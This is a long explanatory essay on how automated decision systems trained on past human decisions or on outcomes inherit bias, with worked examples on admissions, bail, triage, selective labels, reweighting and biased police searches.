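# Training automated systems on past human decisions, and the bias they inherit

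## Two ways to automate a human judgement

Many universities, courts, hospitals and employers now use software to make some of their judgements about people. One way is to build a system that reproduces past staff decisions, as St George's Hospital Medical School in London did with its admissions program in the 1980s. The other is to train a system to predict how well each choice would turn out, and then act on the best predictions. If staff treated one group worse than another for no good reason, a system that copies their decisions may well do the same. Predicting results can avoid this, but only if the record of results is itself fair and covers the right people.

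The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* also describes an older kind of automation, in which programmers turn written rules, such as who qualifies for a state benefit, into code. This method does not learn from data, and it tends to go wrong in different ways, through coding errors or rules too vague to code. The chapter calls the method that predicts results "predictive optimization".

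### Examples, features and labels

Both learning methods use supervised learning. The builder starts with a file of past cases, called examples. Each example has features, the facts known about the case at the time, and a label, the answer the system should learn to give. A training procedure searches for a formula that predicts the labels from the features with as little error as possible. The resulting formula, called the model, predicts labels for new cases whose labels are not yet known.

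*GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a system of this kind that helped the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin choose its PhD students. The examples were 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012. The features were 427 numbers that encoded each applicant's grades, test scores, previous universities, research area and letters of recommendation, and the label was admitted or rejected. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a total *s*, and turns the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so that a total of 0 means 50% and a total of 2 means about 88%. Training finds the weights that best fit the recorded decisions, subject to a penalty on large weights, which pushed all but 58 of them to zero. The output is the probability that the committee would admit the applicant. The training data held no record of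 how anyone's research had gone, so the model does not predict whether the applicant would make a good researcher.

### Choosing the label

Nothing in the training procedure settles what the label should be. A person has to pick it. A decision label records what somebody decided, such as "admitted" or "released on bail". An outcome label records what happened afterwards. Training a model on decision labels and using its predictions in place of the person is imitation. (GRADE went only part of the way, since a human reviewer still looked at every file.)

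For admissions, the usual outcome label is the student's later grade point average. A university that adopts it no longer has to argue about how much weight to give test scores or essays, because the model learns the weights from data. It has to argue instead about whether grades are the right target, and they are at best a partial one. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that ranking applicants by predicted grades would favour people who take easy classes, and that admissions officers also want students with varied interests who will contribute to the wider community.

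For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they mostly made do with existing data when choosing a label. One proposed an admissions model that would predict whether a student's college average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that target for similar jobs. Several were strict about how predictable a target had to be but much less strict about whether it captured what they cared about. One of them used a predictability cut-off of 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The sample was small and recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common these habits are, but the difference in strictness is easy to understand, since only predictability comes as a single number.

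In bail cases, a court decides whether to release a defendant before trial, so the decision label would be the judge's order. According to the same textbook's *Introduction*, criminal risk tools generally learn instead from what defendants did later. Nobody can observe every crime, so the tools' makers use arrests. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) reports that COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in the US justice system, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Another possible label is failure to appear at trial. A court can record this without error, but the label groups defendants who fled with those whose employers would not give them time off.

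Two 2026 models for medical triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, differ in what they were trained to predict. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 133,198 visits to a South Korean hospital. Its features were age, sex, vital signs and a pain score, and its label was the urgency level, from 1 to 5, that the nurse or physician had assigned on arrival. This label treats the staff's rating as correct by definition. The paper reports "under-triage" in 21.7% of cases, meaning that the model rated the patient as less urgent than the staff had, but this figure doesn't show which rating was right. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,842 adults at a Chinese hospital. It labelled each patient by whether a critical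 event (intensive care, mechanical ventilation, resuscitation, death or a documented escalation of treatment) followed within 72 hours of triage, as happened to 214 of them. In the main version of this model, the nurse's urgency level is one feature among many, and training can weight it according to how much it helps predict those events.

The choice of label can matter even when little else differs. *HumanDec* (2026) compares image models trained on the categories people picked with image models trained on the correct categories. The models trained on human choices were better at predicting further human choices in 32 of 36 comparisons, with no clear difference in the other four. They were also better at predicting which wrong answer a person would give in all 36. The models trained on correct categories gave more accurate answers in 22 of the 36 comparisons and less accurate answers in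 only two.

The contrast is unusually clear with pictures because they have correct answers. With people, the two kinds of label overlap. The study by Wu and colleagues counts admission to intensive care as an outcome, but a doctor had to decide on it. An employee's performance review is a manager's judgement, although it looks like an outcome because it comes after the hiring decision. Even death depends partly on what staff did. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, recounts a project from the 1990s in which an algorithm learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, most likely because physicians often sent them straight to intensive care.

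### Why organisations imitate

Organisations want good results, but imitating past decisions has practical advantages, the largest being that the labels already exist. The Texas department had four years of admissions decisions in its database and gained several hundred more every season at no extra cost. To train on outcomes, it would have had to wait years for each cohort to finish its doctorates, and the applicants it rejected would never have had outcomes there. Statisticians call this last problem selective labels, meaning that the outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected.

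Outcomes are hard to collect even when they arrive within days, whereas the nurse's decision that Song and colleagues used as a label was available as soon as it was typed. Wu and colleagues began with 2,518 emergency visits that led to observation or hospital care. They lost 271 because the hospital's databases could not be linked for those visits, 74 because the patient moved to another institution before the result was known, and 92 because nobody could verify what had happened over the full 72 hours.

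Agreement with staff is also easy to test. The builder compares the model's answers with staff decisions left out of its training data and counts the matches. Tal calls this the "label-matching" conception of accuracy and says its main advantage is simplicity, because the person counting needs no expertise in the problem. But a high match rate can be misleading. GRADE matched the committee's decision on 87.1% of 588 applicants in 2013, but as Waters and Miikkulainen acknowledge, a rule that rejected everybody would have matched on 84.4%. Reviewers that year could also see GRADE's scores, and for 362 of the files they only quickly checked the score, so some of the decisions used to test GRADE were themselves based on its output.

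Virginia Tech uses agreement between a human reader and an AI model as a safeguard when scoring application essays. The university, which received 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, used to give each essay to two human readers. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) now describe one human reader and one AI model scoring each essay, with a second human reading it if the scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. The university does not specify in the FAQs which labels the model learned from. Whichever labels were used, this check catches a model that departs from the human reader but will miss any error they share.

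A stronger argument for imitation than convenience is that staff don't have to explain how they reach a judgement. Experienced staff often can't, which is one reason expert systems, an earlier generation of software that tried to write human reasoning down as rules, failed. A model trained on labelled decisions may also pick up some of the aims that staff balance at once and that no single outcome records. It is uncertain how much of that balancing a model learns, because it can match human essay marks fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, without checking whether the essay makes sense.

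### Noise, systematic bias and measurement

Organisations also expect automation to make them more consistent. Manley (2020), in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*, lists "fewer inconsistencies" and lower costs among the reasons they give for automating. But inconsistency is only one way a set of judgements can be wrong.

Noise is random inconsistency. Olivier Sibony defined it in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments". *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* (2021), an extract from the book he wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, says that the result of a patent application depends significantly on which examiner happens to get it. For *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior physicians independently graded 657 emergency cases from the same information, and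 they did not all agree on 155 of them (23.6%).

Systematic bias is error that leans the same way for a group or a type of case. The two fit into one equation:

recorded judgement = true value + *b* + *e*

Here *b* is the lean and *e* is the noise, which can be positive or negative and averages zero. Averaging many independent judgements shrinks *e* but does not change *b*. Suppose the marks that different examiners give to one essay have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of a hundred such marks has a standard deviation of only 1 point. If the examiners also take 5 points off essays from one group, the average mark for one of those essays is still 5 points too low, however many examiners mark it. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point with height. Repeated measurements with an accurate ruler converge on the true figure, but the heights people state on dating websites do not,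 because both sexes exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more.

Real judgements usually contain both kinds of error. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million visits to 21 US emergency departments and estimated that staff had mistriaged about a third of them. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* gives the split for US data on the same triage scale as 28.9% rated too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce such a strong lean towards caution. Sax and colleagues also found that mistriage was associated with patients' social and demographic characteristics.

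In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman said that bias can be recognised in a single decision, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman, whereas noise shows up only across many decisions. He seems right about noise but too optimistic about bias. A rejection letter seldom gives the real reason, and a bias of a few points is invisible until someone compares many similar cases.

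The equation assumes a "true value", but for most of these decisions nobody can observe one. Ability, need for care and dangerousness are target constructs, the things a decision is really about, which may not be directly measurable. A system trains on a performance measure, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write the construct as *Y*\* and the performance measure as *Y*. If *Y*\* is job performance, *Y* might be a supervisor's review; if *Y*\* is creditworthiness, *Y* might be whether the borrower defaulted. A model learns to predict *Y*, so its predictions reproduce any systematic difference between *Y* and *Y*\*, and testing it against more of the same records will not reveal that difference.

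"Bias" in this statistical sense is different from unfair treatment of a group. A shop's delivery estimates are biased if they are always a few hours too early, even if every group of customers is affected equally. Accurate predictions can also raise questions of fairness. Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, so a model that rates them as higher risk may be making no error, but judges are reluctant to punish them more heavily for it because they regard the young as less culpable. Whether a difference in treatment is unfair depends on moral and legal judgements as well as on measurement. A model is biased in both senses when its errors consistently disadvantage one group, because members of that group then lose places, jobs or care by mistake.

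### An example with two groups

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, with equally strong records, apply to an organisation. In each group, 70 would do well if accepted. A panel accepts 60 people from A, of whom 45 do well, and 45 from B, of whom 36 do well. Supervisors then rate everyone who was accepted. They recognise all 45 successes in A but only 27 of the 36 in B, and they never rate a failure as a success.

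| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do well if accepted | 70 | 70 |
| Accepted by the panel | 60 | 45 |
| Accepted and did well | 45 | 36 |
| Accepted, did well and rated a success | 45 | 27 |

The panel's acceptances and rejections are decision labels. Doing well is the target construct, and the supervisors' rating is the performance measure, which the organisation could use as an outcome label. The organisation's files contain the applicants' records, the panel's decisions and the ratings. They do not show that supervisors overlooked nine people from B who did well, and they contain no results for the 95 people the panel rejected, of whom 25 from A and 34 from B would have done well.

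## The theory of learning from past decisions

The panel in the example accepted 60% of group A and 45% of group B, though the two groups were equally strong. A simple description of how the panel decides is enough to predict what a system trained on its decisions will do.

### The decision as a threshold rule

Suppose that the panel gives every applicant a score and accepts those who clear a bar *t*. The score combines merit, a group penalty and noise, so the panel accepts when

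*m* − *d* + *e* > *t*

Here *m* is merit, as the panel judges it from the recorded features. The penalty *d* is zero for group A and a positive number for group B. The noise *e* takes a new value for each applicant. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth start from a similar rule in their theorems about models trained on outcomes.

We can reproduce the example by assuming that the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points and that everyone's record is worth 2.5 points more than the bar. An applicant from A then passes if the noise is above −2.5, which happens 60% of the time. If the panel takes 3.8 points off applicants from B, they start 1.3 points below the bar, and 45% of them pass. Nobody at the organisation sees the noise, what the records are worth or the size of the deduction.

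### What an ideal imitator learns

Take the 100 past applicants from A, who have identical features. The model has to give all of them the same prediction *q*, because it has nothing to tell them apart. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, its average squared error is 0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*², which is smallest when *q* = 0.6. Log loss, the usual error measure for models of GRADE's type, has its minimum in the same place. So an ideal imitator, meaning one with unlimited data and a flexible enough formula, learns the probability that the panel would accept somebody with those features. If *F*(*z*) is the share of noise values below *z*, and the noise is symmetrical, that probability is

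*P*(accept) = *F*(*m* − *d* − *t*)

The individual noise values are gone, and noise now affects the prediction only through the shape of *F*, which determines how fast the probability rises with merit. The penalty is still subtracted from merit, so an applicant from B who loses 3.8 points to it gets the same prediction as someone whose record is 3.8 points weaker.

More data makes the estimated gap more precise, but it is still an estimate of how the panel behaves. With 100 past applicants in each group, the estimated gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 7 points, so an analyst might wonder whether it was chance. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error is 0.7 points.

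The penalty can also differ between reviewers. If half the reviewers take nothing off applicants from B and the other half take off 7.6 points, group B's acceptance rate is again about 45%, and the pooled file looks the same as before. Kannan (2023), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, hopes that training on a diverse set of decision-makers would reduce inherited bias. It would if their biases pointed in different directions. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, are less hopeful about pooling, because most of the people in the pool may hold the same stereotypes.

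Reviewers also use information that never reaches the file. Stanford Engineering's *Which is more fair* gives the example of a judge who notices that a defendant's family has come to court. If family support is equally common in both groups, its effect on the decisions is just noise in the imitator's training data. If it is more common in A, the imitator learns a gap that partly reflects something relevant to the decision, and nothing in the file distinguishes that part from a penalty. The example avoids this difficulty by assuming that the two groups are equally good, but a real organisation would have to find out whether they are.

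### Amplification by a cutoff

The organisation still has to turn the predicted probabilities into decisions. If it held a lottery, using each prediction as the chance of acceptance, it would accept about 60 people from A and 45 from B, as the panel did, but few organisations would want to do that. A more natural procedure is to accept everyone whose prediction exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the system accepts all 100 applicants from A and nobody from B, which widens the gap in acceptance rates from 15 percentage points to 100. Ranking the applicants and filling the panel's 105 places from the top is hardly better, since it takes everyone from A and only five people from B.

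The extra gap comes from removing the noise in the panel's decisions. With symmetrical noise, *F*(*m* − *d* − *t*) is above 0.5 exactly when *m* − *d* > *t*, which is the panel's rule without the noise. After the penalty, applicants from B were slightly below the bar, and 45 of them got in only because the panel was inconsistent. Removing noise is usually an advantage, and is one reason models of human judges have often outperformed the judges in laboratory studies, but here it gives the penalty its full effect.

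The example is extreme because everyone has the same record. If merit instead followed a bell curve in both groups, centred on the bar with a standard deviation of 10 points, the panel would accept 50% of A and 39% of B, and the system would accept 50% and 35%. The gap still grows, from 11 percentage points to 15, but most applicants are now far enough from the bar that 3.8 points do not change the system's decision.

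### Hiding the group, and proxy features

Leaving group membership out of the data closes the gap between the two groups' predictions, provided nothing else in the file reveals membership. The 200 applicants are then identical in the data, and because the panel accepted 105 of them, the model predicts 0.525 for each. The penalty still lowers the predictions, since a panel without it would have accepted 60% of both groups, but it now lowers them equally for everyone.

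This rarely works in practice. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) and *The Price of Diversity* (Bandi and Bertsimas, 2021) both describe it as largely ineffective, because other features carry the same information. These proxies don't have to be very accurate. Suppose 80 of the applicants from B and 20 of those from A live in one postcode. The panel accepted 48 of these 100 people and 57 of the 100 who live elsewhere, so the model predicts 0.48 for the postcode and 0.57 for everywhere else. With a cutoff of 0.5, it rejects everyone in the postcode.

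| Who decides | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|
| The panel | 60 | 45 |
| Imitator that sees the group, cutoff 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitator without group or proxy, cutoff 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Imitator without group but with postcode, cutoff 0.5 | 80 | 20 |

Although the postcode indicates the wrong group for one person in five, the system's gap between the groups is still four times the panel's. The system also turns down 20 people from A whom the panel never penalised. In this example, a feature brings the prediction below 0.5 when more than two thirds of the people who have it belong to B.

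The panel ignored postcodes. Training gives them weight only because they help to predict the panel's decisions. The imitator without group or postcode matches 52.5% of those decisions, the one with the postcode matches 54.5%, and the one with the group matches 57.5%. A builder who compares versions by their agreement with past decisions will therefore prefer the ones that discriminate more.

The penalty can be easier to remove if the model is given each applicant's group during training. Once it has learned separate probabilities for the groups, the organisation can enter every new applicant as a member of A, and everybody gets 0.60. This works only if training has put the whole penalty on the group feature. If the panel marked people down for something common in B, such as having attended a particular college, applicants who attended that college will still be penalised.

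### Why error rates do not reveal the problem

A builder checking for unfairness would probably compare error rates across groups. A common standard, equalised odds, requires every group to have the same true positive rate (the share of people deserving a yes who get one) and the same false positive rate (the share of people deserving a no who get a yes). Calculating these rates requires knowing which answer each person deserved, and when the only labels are past decisions, the builder uses those as the deserved answers.

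Kannan points out that a model that copies the human labels exactly has no false positives or false negatives in any group when measured against those labels, so it achieves equalised odds. In the example, an exact copy of the panel has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups. When the same decisions are measured against how people would really have done, both rates differ between the groups. Of the 70 applicants in each group who would do well, the panel accepted 45 from A (64%) and 36 from B (51%). Of the 30 who would not, it accepted 15 from A (50%) and 9 from B (30%). The organisation can't run this second test because it has no results for the people it rejected.

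As Kannan also says, real imitators are not exact copies, because a model has to be simpler than the person it learns from to work on new cases. The test does detect amplification. The system that accepts everyone from A and nobody from B has true and false positive rates of 100% in A and 0% in B, so it fails. But if the builder corrects the system until it passes, its true positive rate *u* and false positive rate *v* are each equal across groups. It then accepts 60*u* + 40*v* people from A and 45*u* + 55*v* from B, a difference of 15(*u* − *v*). The better the system agrees with the panel, the closer *u* − *v* comes to 1, and the closer the gap comes to the panel's 15 points.

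An error-rate test against biased labels can also fail a system that makes the right decisions. Suppose that another panel judges group A perfectly but turns down 14 of the 70 people in B who would do well. A perfect system accepts all 70. Measured against the panel's decisions, those 14 acceptances are mistakes, so the system has a false positive rate of zero in A and 32% in B (14 of the 44 people the panel rejected). *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses this kind of bias and shows that equalised odds rules out the best model, while equal opportunity, a weaker standard that compares only true positive rates, does not. Under certain conditions, the most accurate model that meets this weaker standard on the biased labels is also the best model for the true ones.

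Comparing acceptance rates requires no labels. Dong and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule in US employment law, which presumes an adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of another's. In the example the ratio is 45 to 60, or 75%, so both the panel and its exact copy would fail. The rule is useful for detecting a gap, but it doesn't show why the rates differ. Bandi and Bertsimas define a "biased" dataset by a gap in rates but concede that the gap is not evidence of bias, because the groups may differ in merit. An employer can also satisfy the rule by picking weaker candidates from the minority group, as Dong and colleagues note about a similar interview quota in American football.

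### Barocas and Selbst's legal analysis

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), a legal analysis published in the California Law Review in 2016, was an early full statement of the argument about labels. It warned that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers without any programmer intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) presented the argument to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work. It gives the example of an employer that has consistently rejected jobseekers with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model trained on that employer's decisions may learn to reject women or black applicants, because the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth".

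Barocas and Selbst argue that discrimination law relies on the kind of test that a biased model passes. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group can still be lawful if the employer shows that it is related to the job. Employers usually show this statistically, by checking that scores correlate with some record of how well people do the job. If that record is biased, there is nothing unbiased to compare the model with, and Barocas and Selbst conclude that "standard tests of validity will report good performance". The person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to use. Here the alternative would be to fix the data, but that requires showing how the data went wrong, and an employer that bought its software from a supplier may be unable to change it.

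They treat proxies as a separate problem, using the example of Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. Evolv found that distance from home to work was one of its best predictors, but dropped it because neighbourhoods in the United States are racially segregated. This presumably made its predictions of quitting less accurate. In the postcode example above, the feature predicts only the panel's penalty, so ignoring it reduces only the system's agreement with the panel. A builder who has only decision labels can't tell whether a feature predicts the real outcome or just the panel's bias.

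Barocas and Selbst wrote that when the bias comes from past intentional discrimination, there is frequently "no obvious method to adjust historical data". Computer scientists have since proposed several methods, but all of them need something that the past decisions don't contain, either an assumption about the truth or new information.

### Reweighting the labels

Jiang and Nachum, who worked at Google, supply an assumption. They suppose that behind the recorded labels there are true ones which treat the groups fairly by some chosen standard. They also suppose that the people who made the decisions stayed as close to the true labels as possible, given that they leaned by a certain amount. (The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities.) It follows that the bias has a definite form:

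biased probability ∝ true probability × exp(−*λc*)

The chosen standard of fairness determines the number *c* for each group and label. The strength of the bias is *λ*, and ∝ means that the probabilities of yes and no are rescaled to add up to 1. If the standard is equal acceptance rates, the bias multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same factor for everyone in a group. The threshold rule with a constant penalty produces nearly the same pattern.

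Because the form of the bias is known, the algorithm can undo it by weighting each training case in proportion to exp(*λc*). In the example, people from B whom the panel accepted and people from A whom it rejected get a weight of about 0.575, and everyone else gets about 0.425. This makes the weighted acceptance rate 0.526 in both groups. Nobody knows *λ* in advance, so the algorithm trains a model, measures the remaining gap, adjusts the weights and trains again. It never changes a label, which Jiang and Nachum consider an advantage because the law might treat altered labels as falsified data.

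Bandi and Bertsimas, by contrast, flip a set proportion of the yes and no labels in each group, choosing the flips that let the model fit best. A constraint keeps the average of selected merit measures, such as law school grades, close to its original value among the people labelled yes. In case studies of parole, bar admission and lending, they found that equalising acceptance rates worsened those measures only slightly and sometimes improved them. This is encouraging if the measures are fair, but it doesn't show that the labels they flipped had been wrong.

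Reweighting has the same weakness. If 70 people in each group would do well, equal acceptance rates are a sensible target. If only 50 in group B would, the same file of 60 and 45 acceptances would produce the same weights, and reweighting would introduce a bias. Even when the groups are equal, the method's result of 0.526 is lower than the 0.60 that a panel without the penalty would have given both. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether the panel was too hard on B or too easy on A, and the method gives a rate between the two groups' rates. Jiang and Nachum extend it to equal opportunity, which allows the groups to differ in merit, but the formula for that standard contains the true labels, which the builder doesn't have.

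*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its simulations, reweighting could shift errors onto smaller groups where the condition being predicted was more common. It adds that reweighting may correct harm when the labels undercount a group's true cases, for example because doctors screen its members less often. Someone deciding whether to reweight therefore needs to know which way the labels are wrong. *Recovering from Biased Data* finds that reweighting works well, but only once the direction of the bias is specified.

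### Learning from the decision-makers with the best records

Another approach is to be more selective about whose decisions the model copies. Stanford Engineering describes a proposal by Jure Leskovec, Hima Lakkaraju and their collaborators to study the track records of the people in the training data and give more weight to those with proven records. If half the reviewers penalise group B and half don't, a model trained only on the second half learns 0.60 for both groups. In medicine, a doctor might have a good record if they often send wheezing patients home without a powerful asthma drug and those patients seldom return with an attack.

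This assumes that somebody in the organisation decides fairly, and that the record can show who it is. A record that covers only accepted people can mislead. In the example, 75% of the people accepted from A do well, compared with 80% of those accepted from B, as one would expect if the panel held B to a higher standard. A harsher reviewer may look like a better one by that measure. The Stanford researchers partly avoid this problem by using the most lenient judges, who release the most defendants and so leave the fewest outcomes unknown.

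When the right answer is a matter of expert opinion, as with many diagnoses, somebody has to pay for a panel to establish it. In *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality*, Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2021) estimate each expert's accuracy from many ordinary decisions and a few verified ones. Their method starts with the share of the expert's verified decisions that were correct, then makes a second estimate using machine learning that also draws on the experts' unverified decisions. It uses whichever estimate seems more reliable, or a mix of the two. When few answers were verified, it improved on the best alternative by up to 88%.

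Comparing experts' accuracy requires that their cases come from the same distribution. If a hospital sends its hardest patients to its best doctors, those doctors may look worse than their colleagues. Even a precise estimate of overall accuracy is a poor guide to fairness when one group is small. Suppose that 10% of patients belong to group B and the rest to group A. A doctor who is right about 90% of group A and 60% of group B has an overall accuracy of 87%, which is higher than that of a colleague who is right about 85% of both groups. An organisation that wants to copy its fairest decision-makers has to measure accuracy separately for each group, which requires more verified answers.

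### Estimating human bias from verified answers

Dong and colleagues (2024) use inherited bias to estimate how biased each decision-maker is. They train one imitator for each person, assuming it will pick up that person's bias. They then adjust the cutoffs so that the ratio of the number of people each imitator accepts to the number its human accepted is the same throughout. Without this adjustment, the estimate would include bias added by training, such as the amplification that a cutoff of 0.5 causes. Finally, they run all the imitators on a small set of cases with verified answers and estimate each person's bias as the gap between the groups' true positive rates under that person's imitator.

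This method can test every decision-maker on the whole verified set, including cases they never saw. Suppose ten recruiters handled 1,000 applicants whom a panel has verified as qualified, half from each group. Checking each recruiter only on their own 100 applicants leaves 50 people per group, and the estimated gap has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, nearly as large as the 13-point gap in the example (64% against 51%). Testing each recruiter on all 1,000 cases reduces the standard error to about 3 points.

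That is only useful if the imitators accurately reproduce how the humans decide. The theoretical guarantee holds when each imitator has a mathematical form that matches how its human decides, and when everyone's cases and the verified cases come from the same distribution. The first condition is hard to meet, although Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the alternatives in tests with several kinds of bias. One alternative was Confident Learning, a widely used technique for finding wrong labels. It assumes that errors are random within each class of label, so it isn't designed for errors that fall mostly on one group.

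Verified answers can also help to correct decisions directly. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky (2020), in *Augmented Fairness*, keep the human decision-maker but override some decisions with a few short rules. Their algorithm starts with no verified answers and acquires a limited number, concentrating on cases where its current rules are least certain. In one test, a simulated decision-maker predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. It was wrong 16% of the time, and its true positive rates for men and women differed by 18 percentage points. Adding the rules reduced that difference to 4 points and raised the error rate to 17%. One of the rules predicted a high income for certain educated people whose recorded relationship was "wife", so the correction depended on a proxy for sex.

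All this depends on the people who verify the answers being unbiased. For recruitment, Dong and colleagues suggest a panel of senior recruiters with no time limit, since time pressure is known to make bias worse. The panel should make fewer hasty mistakes. But if its members mark down group B for the same reasons as other recruiters, its answers will contain the same penalty, and a biased recruiter who agrees with them will appear unbiased.

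## The theory of learning from outcomes

If the organisation in the example trains a model on who did well instead of whom the panel accepted, the label no longer includes the panel's penalty. But the panel still determined whose results the organisation has, and supervisors judged those results, so bias can get in at either point.

### Selective labels

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the term "selective labels" to a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues and describes a case from a microlending company. Loan officers had approved some applications and rejected others, and only the approved loans had repayment records. When a model predicted that an approved borrower would default, D'Amour could check the prediction against those records. But D'Amour could not check the model's choice to lend to someone the officers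 had rejected, because that loan was never made.

This limits how well anyone can judge such a model. Suppose a model accepts all 100 applicants from group B. The panel accepted 45 of them, of whom 36 did well. Nobody knows how the other 55 would have done, so the total who would do well could be anything from 36 to 91. D'Amour shows that the uncertainty about a model's performance is proportional to the share of people whom the model would accept but the humans rejected. Collecting more cases from the same panel doesn't shrink that share. A trial that randomly assigns cases to two different human procedures can narrow the range, because each procedure reveals some outcomes that the other doesn't.

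A builder can still train a model on the accepted people and apply it to everyone. This assumes that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded features would do equally well, which is usually false because staff had reasons for their choices. In the example, everyone has the same record, but 75% of the people the panel accepted from A did well, and only 62.5% of those it rejected (25 of 40) would have. Some of what looked like noise in the panel's decisions must have been useful information that wasn't recorded.

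### A model of biased police searches

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) work out how this kind of selection affects a model when the people selecting are prejudiced. Their main case is a police officer deciding whether to search a pedestrian for contraband. *Y* is 1 if the pedestrian is carrying contraband and 0 if not. *X* is what police record, such as the pedestrian's age and the time and place of the stop. *U* is what the officer notices but isn't in the data, such as the pedestrian's behavior. *R* is 1 for African Americans and 0 for whites.

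The officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost *c* for every search. A prejudiced officer also gains an extra *τ* from searching an African American. It follows that the officer searches when

*P*(*Y* = 1 given *X*, *U*, *R*) ≥ *c* − *τR*

With *c* = 0.30 and *τ* = 0.10, the officer searches whites who seem at least 30% likely to be carrying something and African Americans who seem at least 20% likely. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The officer estimates everyone's chances correctly but acts as if searching African Americans were worth more. The bias lowers the threshold here, whereas the panel's penalty raised it for group B, because being selected for a search is a burden.

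A data scientist then receives *X*, *R* and the result of each search, but never sees *U* and has no value of *Y* for people the police didn't search.

### Three ways to train on the same searches

A simple example shows how much depends on the label. In it, people with identical recorded characteristics fall into four equal groups, with a 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% chance of carrying contraband, according to behaviour that only the officer sees. The true average is 25% for both races. With *c* = 0.30, officers search the riskiest half of the whites and find contraband on 35% of those they search. For African Americans, the figures depend on *τ*.

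| Officers' bias *τ* | Contraband rate among African Americans searched | Share of African Americans searched | Share of all African Americans searched and found with contraband |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |
| 0.20 | 25% | 100% | 25% |

If the data scientist trains a model to predict contraband using only the people searched, it learns the first of these percentages. Its prediction for whites stays at 35%, while its prediction for African Americans falls as the officers become more prejudiced. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal: the more the decision-makers discriminated against a group, the more the model favours it. Their proof is short. For African Americans with given recorded characteristics, the prediction is

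*μ* + the average of *U*\* among people with *U*\* ≥ *c* − *τ* − *μ*

Here *μ* is the true contraband rate among them, and *U*\* is how far the officer's extra information moves a person's chance above or below *μ*. A larger *τ* lowers the threshold for *U*\*. This adds people who looked less suspicious, so the average of *U*\* cannot rise.

If the model instead predicts whether the police searched someone, it learns the next column, which rises with *τ*. The model then imitates the police and inherits their bias. Rambachan and Roth note that human decisions are a common label in automated hiring.

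The last column comes from training on everybody and counting people the police didn't search as having no contraband. Builders of some medical models do something similar when they count untested patients as healthy. This fills the gaps in the data, but the label again depends on the search decision, so the model inherits the bias.

With *τ* = 0.20 the police search every African American, so both outcome labels give the correct rate of 25% for them. Both labels give the wrong rate for whites, 35% with one and 17.5% with the other. A model can therefore be accurate about the group that suffered the discrimination and still compare it wrongly with everyone else.

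Bias reversal describes what happens as prejudice increases, and it doesn't imply that the resulting model is fair. Rambachan and Roth claim only that if a model trained on prejudiced searches is unfair to African Americans, one trained on unprejudiced searches would be at least as unfair, because it would treat them more harshly and treat whites the same. The same logic applies to affirmative action: if past decision-makers held a group to a lower standard, a model trained on the outcomes may rank that group lower.

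### Hiring, and models that don't see the group

In hiring, lending and admissions, discrimination keeps people out of the data instead of adding them. A prejudiced manager demands more of African American applicants, so fewer get jobs. Those who do had to be more promising in ways that aren't recorded, so a model trained on their performance overestimates the rest of their group. The result is again bias reversal, but more prejudice now makes the predictions for African Americans less accurate, in the group's favour, whereas in policing it made them more accurate.

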